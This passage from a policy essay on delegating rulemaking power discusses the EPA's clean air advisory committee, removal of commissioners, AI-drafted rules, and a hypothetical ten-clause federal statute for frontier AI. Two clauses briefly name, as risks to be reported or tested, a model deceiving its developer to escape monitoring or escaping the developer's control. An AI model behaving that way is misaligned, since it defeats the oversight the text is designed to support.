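Within the narrow range, the agency can't use most of what it would learn, so it picks 11 days without trying to learn more. The legislature loses 10, more than the 9 it would have lost by setting the number at 10 days itself. A drafter who distrusts an agency can thus bind it so tightly that it stops learning. The figures are invented, and a drafter can't use Bawn's argument or Gailmard and Patty's to work out how much an agency will learn if given a certain amount of freedom.

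### The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee

The committee that Congress created in 1977 to advise the EPA on national air quality standards is probably the longest test of an expertise requirement in American regulation. Under the Clean Air Act, its seven members must include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one person from a state air pollution agency. The committee must review the standards every five years and recommend changes. If an EPA proposal differs from the recommendations in an important respect, the agency must explain why.

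From 2006 to 2024 the EPA made eleven decisions on the main health standards for ozone and for fine particles, which have both a yearly and a daily limit. In eight of them it chose a level within the committee's advice, counting the majority view where members disagreed. It departed from the advice three times:

| Year | Standard | Committee's advice | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Fine particles, yearly | 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre | Kept 15 |
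| 2008 | Ozone | 60 to 70 parts per billion | Set 75 |
| 2024 | Fine particles, daily | 25 to 30 micrograms per cubic metre | Kept 35 |

In all three departures, the EPA chose a weaker standard than the committee had advised. Courts reviewed the first two. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the particle standard back because the EPA had not explained it adequately, and in 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12. In 2013 the same court upheld the health standard for ozone, because the committee had not made clear whether its upper limit of 70 rested on science or on a judgement about how much risk to accept. The EPA had to give scientific reasons only for rejecting scientific advice. A commentary on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' articles, calls agreement with the committee both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court. The ozone case shows that agreement is not always necessary,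 but an agency that ignores the committee clearly takes a risk.

It is safer to change the committee. During the first Trump administration, the EPA replaced members and disbanded a separate panel of particle specialists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reconvened the specialists, and in 2019 they recommended a yearly limit of 8 to 10. Most members of the official committee, under a new chair, Tony Cox, favoured keeping 12, and the EPA kept it. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the Trump appointees, though two of them were among the seven members then appointed, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. In 2022 a majority of the new committee recommended 8 to 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9.

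New studies appeared between the two official recommendations, but the dismissed specialists had already reached the same range as the later recommendation from the earlier evidence. The change of members therefore probably explains more of the difference than the new studies do.

In January 2025 the members learned by email that the EPA was "resetting" the committee, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The EPA said it wanted to reverse the politicisation of the Biden years. It named a new committee in March 2026, again with Cox as chair, and the members first met in public on July 22, almost 18 months after the dismissals. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, found no academic researchers on the new committee, though they usually fill most of the seats and many had been nominated. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes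 EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* defends Cox and another appointee as eminent figures and criticises the Biden administration's 2021 dismissals. The association has ties to both men, but its complaint about the dismissals is fair, since both administrations have now removed members they inherited.

The Act reserves seats for three kinds of member and leaves the choice of the others to the EPA's head, whom the committee is meant to check. It also provides no remedy if the committee has no members. The EPA's children's health panel (CHPAC) has had no members since terms ended in February 2026, according to a September letter from former CHPAC members (2026). *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are reassembling former members of both panels. The EPA must respond to the official clean air committee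 but has no duty to respond to the reassembled panels.

### Experts from the regulated companies

Capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the people the statute protects. It usually leads to shortfall, though large firms may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) lists one member from the steelmaker Nucor and another from a manufacturer of carbon black, a soot-like material used in tyres.

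The problem is harder with AI, because the companies that build the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them. Banning anyone with industry ties could leave a committee that doesn't understand what it is regulating. A conflict-of-interest rule can also favour one side. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised them. The rule excluded many academics while leaving company employees eligible, and courts rejected it in 2020.

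The EU's AI Act puts companies and independent experts in separate bodies. Companies sit on an advisory forum with civil society groups and academics, while a scientific panel admits only experts independent of every AI provider. The panel can warn the Commission that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk, and can ask it to demand documents from the developer, which partly makes up for the members' distance from the companies. But the Commission need not act on a warning, and the Act does not impose a duty to answer like the EPA's.

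### Commissioners the President can dismiss

American legislators traditionally made agencies independent by giving commissioners fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissing them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, the only grounds the statute allowed. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It held that the President must be able to remove at will officials who exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules.

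The justices also disagreed about expertise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress had built to make nonpartisan, technical decisions. The majority replied that freedom from the President does not produce "technocratic governance" and often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. The FTC's history gives this some support, since the agency largely followed its Senate subcommittee in the 1970s. But a drafter worried about drift has little reason to prefer an agency that follows the current President to one that follows the current Congress, because neither agency is necessarily loyal to the Congress that passed the law.

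The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Court ruled for Fed governor Lisa Cook on the same day as *Slaughter*, but Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes that ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower officials from removal. That question matters more to Gailmard and Patty's argument than the commissioners' position does, because career staff do most of the learning.

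Congress can still control how a commission decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or more than a simple majority to adopt a rule. Suppose a commission has five seats, three of them held by the President's party, and needs a four-fifths vote to adopt a rule. If the law counts only sitting members, the President can dismiss the two opponents and the other three can adopt rules on their own. If it requires four votes however many seats are filled, the dismissals leave the commission unable to make rules. The second version is a good check on overreach, but a President who wants no new rules could use it to block them.

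### Rules drafted with AI

The Transportation Department lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the first year of the second Trump administration, including more than 100 lawyers. It also plans to have Google's Gemini draft its rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told staff the model could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule that had not yet been published.

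Faster drafting could make late rules less common. It would have helped less with the rule on drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, where the hard part was deciding who should give way.

US law already limits how far an agency can rely on such a draft. Courts set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, work out what follows, partly from older cases about mathematical models:

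- the agency must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the result;
- officials must weigh the evidence and the significant comments themselves;
- they may not simply approve what the model produced.

Both writers work for Governing for Impact, a legal group critical of the administration's plans, and they call their analysis provisional. Part of it rests on the tendency of language models to invent facts and agree with their users, and that part weakens as models improve. The rest would hold even for a model that made no mistakes, because an agency has to give its own reasons, and officials who adopt a conclusion without examining it have none.

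Judges may find that hard to police. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its answer may not be how it reached the answer, and compares this to pretext, where an agency hides its real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived. But judges rarely look behind an agency's published explanation, and agencies already relied on work their officials had not done. An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, notes that agencies often hire contractors to summarise public comments, so AI mainly changes the speed and scale.

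In 2025 two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether hundreds of humanities grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The government argued in court that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context, but in May 2026 the judge held that the classifications were the government's own, as Ascher (2026) recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*. The decision rested on free speech and equal protection, so it does not settle what reasons an agency must give for a rule, but the same reasoning would make an agency answerable for every sentence of an AI-written draft it adopts.

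Checking an AI-written draft still takes people who know the subject. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that verifying an AI-written record would take longer than having experts compile it. That depends on how often the draft is wrong, which a department that has lost its specialists will struggle to find out. Skerry also reports that Southern California's air regulator rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, which suggests officials will need help just to read public comments.

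Supporters also see AI as a way to find drift. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* says that software could search the federal rulebook for rules that deviate from their statutes. Software could probably compare dates, definitions and lists of covered firms quickly, but it would not settle disputes like the one over broadband, where the judges and the FCC read the same definitions differently. The results would also depend on the instructions. The same software could list duties that agencies have never carried out, but DOGE, which proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, had little reason to ask for that.

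## A worked example: drafting a delegation for frontier AI

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so a drafter can still choose every part of the delegation. Three states have already passed laws on these models, and members of Congress have several drafts to work from.

### What the existing texts delegate

The earliest law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers to report serious incidents and to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they will find and reduce catastrophic risks. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,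 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require yearly outside audits.

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so it faces the same January 3, 2027 cut-off as the vehicle and chip bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is narrower and covers public information about models. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes an October Politico report that the AI company had been pitching a draft bill to lawmakers.

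| Text | Status | Who writes rules | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Office of Emergency Services | Only which federal incident-reporting rules count as equivalent |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Whatever it needs to carry out the act |
| Illinois act | Law, in force January 1, 2027 | Emergency management agency | Only which federal rules count as equivalent, plus forms and fees |
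| FRONTIER Act | Bill | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Contents of safety frameworks, licences for evaluators, what counts as a major change to a model, higher thresholds |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Bill | Federal Trade Commission | Public information on training data and algorithms |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Nobody sets standards for evaluators or models | Evaluators only register with the Commerce Department |

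California and Illinois delegate very little to agencies because each developer does much of the work that an agency would normally do. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, so it has a reason to promise less in it.

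Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. But New York's office may also adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. When Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version copies California's definitions and leaves any further detail to the office.

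The California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act also differ in the purposes, dates and advice that surround the power:

| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Findings, and a stated intent to create more transparency | None | None |
| Deadline for rules | None | None | 180 days after enactment, for three sets of rules |
| Expiry of the power | None | None | None, though emergency orders lapse |
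| Review | Yearly advice to the Legislature on definitions, from January 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from January 2029 | Every year for framework rules, every two years for thresholds |
| Expertise | Advice must take account of academics, industry and others | Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety | Expert panels on licences for evaluators |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the bill's rulemaking power "narrow". The bill lists the subjects for rulemaking, but one of them is the minimum content of every large developer's safety framework, which could be most of what matters. The bill has no purpose clause to guide the choice of that content. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters say they want uniform safety standards and less red tape for small firms, but the bill doesn't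 state either aim as a purpose.

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are also weak. It requires notice and comment within 180 days, about a third of the time an average federal rulemaking takes, so the Under Secretary would probably miss the deadlines or use interim final rules. The biggest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one, so that duty never starts if the Under Secretary licenses nobody. The FAA controls the second drone deadline in the same way.

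### Ten clauses

The hypothetical delegation below gives an Office in the Commerce Department power over incident reports and pre-release tests for the largest models.

1. This Act aims first to prevent catastrophic harm, meaning a single event in which an AI model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It aims second to let developers release models without needless cost or delay. Every rule must further the first aim. If two rules would further it about equally well, the Office must choose the one that costs developers less.
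2. This Act covers every general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning.
3. The Office may by rule move the threshold to any figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. It may also designate a model below the threshold if published tests show that the model is as dangerous as a covered one. A designation lasts a year, and no more than five may be in force at once.
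4. From six months after enactment, a developer must tell the Office within 72 hours of learning that someone has stolen a covered model's weights, that the developer has lost control of the model, that the model has deceived the developer to escape monitoring, or that the model has contributed to catastrophic harm.
5. The Office must make rules for testing covered models before release. The tests must cover help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and the ability to escape the developer's control. The Office must publish proposed rules within 6 months of enactment and final rules within 24 months of enactment.
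6. If no final testing rule is in force 24 months after enactment, or at any later time, a developer must have an independent tester examine each new covered model for the dangers in clause 5, and must send the Office the results 30 days before release.
7. The Office may not require its approval for training or releasing a model, make a developer wait more than 30 days after sending in test results, or regulate the opinions a model expresses. It may not do these things through guidance or enforcement either. It may not announce that it will leave any part of this Act unenforced.
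8. Every two years from enactment, the Office must decide whether to keep, change or repeal the threshold and each rule, and must publish its reasons.
9. The Office's powers to make rules and designate models end five years after enactment unless Congress renews them by law. Each chamber must vote on a five-year renewal at least three months before that date. If the powers end, existing rules and the duties in clauses 4 and 6 continue.
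10. A panel of nine specialists with no financial ties to any developer advises the Office. The Office appoints them from a list that the National Academy of Sciences supplies, and the Academy fills any seat that stays empty for 90 days. The panel must publish advice on testing within 9 months of enactment and before each review. The Office must answer every recommendation in writing when it makes or reviews a rule.

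The California and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10²⁶, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Clause 4 follows the FRONTIER Act more closely than California's law, which gives developers 15 days to report and counts stolen weights only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. By then the warning may be too late to be useful.

Clause 1 ranks the aims, and the 30-day limit in clause 7 stops the Office from using a tiny safety gain to justify a year's wait. Clause 6 depends only on a date and applies directly to developers, because the Energy Department escaped the light bulb default by disputing whether officials had met its conditions. The words "or at any later time" cover the case where a court strikes down a rule. Clause 9 requires a law because, under *Chadha*, Congress could not extend the Office's powers by a vote alone.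 Even the promised vote is not guaranteed, since each chamber can change its own procedures.

The draft gives nobody the power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, by a provisional order that lapses after 45 days or a final order that lapses after 90 unless renewed on a fresh finding. That power would be a separate delegation with its own dangers. The draft also does not preempt state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, with no end date, although Mollenkamp, writing for CQ Roll Call, reported that the sponsors' June draft limited the bar on state AI laws to three years. If Congress adds such a bar here, it should end when the Office's powers do. Otherwise, states could not replace a regulator that had stopped writing rules.

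### The dates

If Congress enacted the draft on March 1, 2027, the clauses would produce this timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The Act becomes law |
| May 30, 2027 | The Academy starts filling any panel seats the Office has left empty |
| September 1, 2027 | Incident reporting starts, and proposed testing rules are due |
| December 1, 2027 | The panel's advice is due, whether or not the Office has proposed anything |
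| March 1, 2029 | Final rules are due, or the default applies. The first review is due |
| March 1, 2031 | The second review is due |
| December 1, 2031 | Last day for both chambers to vote on renewal |
| March 1, 2032 | The Office's powers end unless Congress has renewed them |

The Office gets 547 days between the proposal and the final rule, about what agencies usually need. The second review is due a year before the powers end, so Congress would have it when debating renewal.

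The deadline for final rules is awkward because it falls 40 days after a new presidential term starts on January 20, 2029. Under the Congressional Review Act, the next Congress could cancel a rule finished late in 2028, while an unfinished rule would pass to new officials who may not want it. The default would apply if Congress cancelled the rule or the new officials did not finish it. Moving the deadline to September 2028 would reduce the problem but leave the Office only a year to turn its proposal into a final rule.

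### An Office that opposes the law

Suppose the person running the Office thinks the Act is a mistake and does nothing. Clause 4 still makes developers report incidents from September 2027, and clause 10 still fills the panel. The default then starts on March 1, 2029. The drawback is that developers have no duty to test for the first two years. Congress could start the default earlier, but then every developer would have to prepare for tests that the Office might replace within months.

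A cleverer opponent would publish a weak rule on time. The rule might require only one page from each developer on how it tests, and because it is a final rule, the default would never apply. It arguably breaks clause 1, since a page of description hardly furthers the first aim, but a court could enforce the clause only if somebody sued. A person who fears a future catastrophe would struggle to show a judge a definite injury, as EPIC did over drones and privacy, so clause 1 would not stop the rule. The simplest repair is to forbid any rule weaker than the default until the 2031 review. The Office would then have to keep even a useless test for two years, which seems an acceptable drawback.

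The Office could also raise the threshold to 10²⁷, which clause 3 allows, and quietly bring no cases. Clause 7 forbids the Office to announce that it won't enforce the Act, as the Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule, but no clause can make officials investigate. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in to its reporting system sue developers for penalties. Adding a similar provision would make it harder for the Office to stop enforcement, but it would also lead to more lawsuits and perhaps conflicting interpretations of the same rule.

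Clause 9 can make matters worse. If the powers lapse in 2032 while a weak rule is in force, the rule remains, and a later Office that wants to strengthen it cannot.

### An Office that wants to extend the law

An eager Office would immediately lower the threshold to 10²⁵, as clause 3 allows. It could not lower the threshold further by rule. It also could not require licences, because clause 7 forbids that with little room for interpretation. If it tried to regulate biased or misleading chatbots, the definition of catastrophic harm in clause 1 would be an obstacle.

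Developers can afford lawyers and would have an obvious injury, so a court would probably hear any dispute about these limits. The case would take time, and a judge might suspend the rules for a year or two. But the default would apply during the suspension, so a developer would gain less by suing to delay testing.

The draft's weak point is that it barely limits the cost of testing. The Office could demand hundreds of tests lasting a year, and the 30-day limit would start only when the developer sent in the results. Clause 1 makes the Office choose the cheaper of two equally good rules, but ties are usually rare under a strict ranking like this, because a longer list of tests will nearly always find a little more danger than a shorter one.

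A cap on testing costs would help. If the cap were 1 percent of training costs, a developer that spent $2 billion training a model would pay at most $20 million for tests. The cap would work badly for a dangerous model that was cheap to train, since $10 million of training would allow only $100,000 of testing.

### A cheaper way to train

Suppose that by March 2028 a new method produces the same abilities with a hundredth of the computing. A model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations now needs 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both the threshold and the lowest figure the Office may choose under clause 3. The Office therefore cannot lower the threshold far enough to cover the model. Even if it could, a rulemaking of average length that began in March 2028 would not finish until late July 2029.

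The power to designate models stays useful for a while, because the Office can use it without a rulemaking. But if twenty developers build such models, five designations would cover only a quarter of them. The Office would also have to find the models first, because developers below the threshold don't have to report to it. And a developer couldn't know before training whether the Act would apply. California's law directs the state's technology department to prefer definitions that let developers know this in advance. Designation is faster but doesn't give developers that notice.

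The existing texts would work less well. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, but the bill allows only increases. In California and Illinois, the legislature would have to amend the law. California's Legislature seems to have expected this, since it wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

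### A budget cut

Suppose the Office loses 48 of its 60 staff. The duties in clauses 4 and 6 would continue, because developers carry them out and pay for them. The remaining twelve people would probably miss the rulemaking deadline and the reviews, so the default would become permanent, and developers would keep running the tests Congress had in mind in 2027. The Office would also have hardly anyone to read incident reports.

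Nothing in the ten clauses or the FRONTIER Act prevents this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no money and no special pay for experts, while the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge fees, but only to cover the cost of a register of developers.

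Illinois has a better model, in which its agency charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act, including any shortfall from earlier years. If the Office cost $24 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would pay $3 million. A fee clause would remove the easiest way to underfund the Office, but Congress could still attach a rider forbidding it to spend the money. The Office might also become reluctant to offend the few companies that fund it, though less so if the Act makes the fees compulsory.

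### The case against delegating at all

Congress could write the duties into the statute and leave enforcement to the courts, so that no agency could weaken or extend the rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, which makes mandatory transparency the better starting point. Legislators may also fear how a President would use delegated rulemaking power, since the President can now dismiss almost any official who holds it.

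Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Outside evaluators would examine the models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

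But leaving out the agency gives the evaluators the discretion to decide what a good test is. They could certify themselves, and Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objects that the draft would block state laws on frontier AI while never letting Commerce set standards, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic will rewrite part of the draft.

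The case against delegating is stronger for a state than for Congress. California's Legislature gets yearly advice on its definitions and can act on it, and other states can try something else. A federal statute that displaces state law and that no agency can update is hard to defend for a technology that changes this quickly.

### The case for a much looser grant

New York's grant goes to the other extreme. A federal version could say that the Office may make whatever rules it needs to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. An Office with that power could have dealt with the cheaper training method in one rule, without a floor or a limit of five designations. If Gailmard and Patty are right, the Office would also have more reason to learn about the technology. Every number in the ten clauses is a guess made in 2027, and a looser grant contains fewer guesses that could turn out wrong.

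A loose grant is only as broad as judges allow. Under *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine, federal judges may refuse to read a phrase like "as needed" as granting power over a whole industry, and the FCC lost its broadband rules in a dispute over similarly general definitions. A specific power to move a threshold or designate a model is easier to defend. This risk is smaller in New York, because *Loper Bright* does not govern how its courts read state statutes. But an office that may make rules as needed may also decide that none are needed, and nobody could then sue it for missing a deadline.

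A drafter can adopt part of the looser approach by removing the limit of five designations, which would probably be the best single change to the ten clauses. The limit does little to restrain an eager Office, since each designation already needs published evidence and lapses after a year, and it would do real harm if cheap training became widespread. The deadlines and the default should stay, because without them a hostile Office could leave developers with no duty to test.
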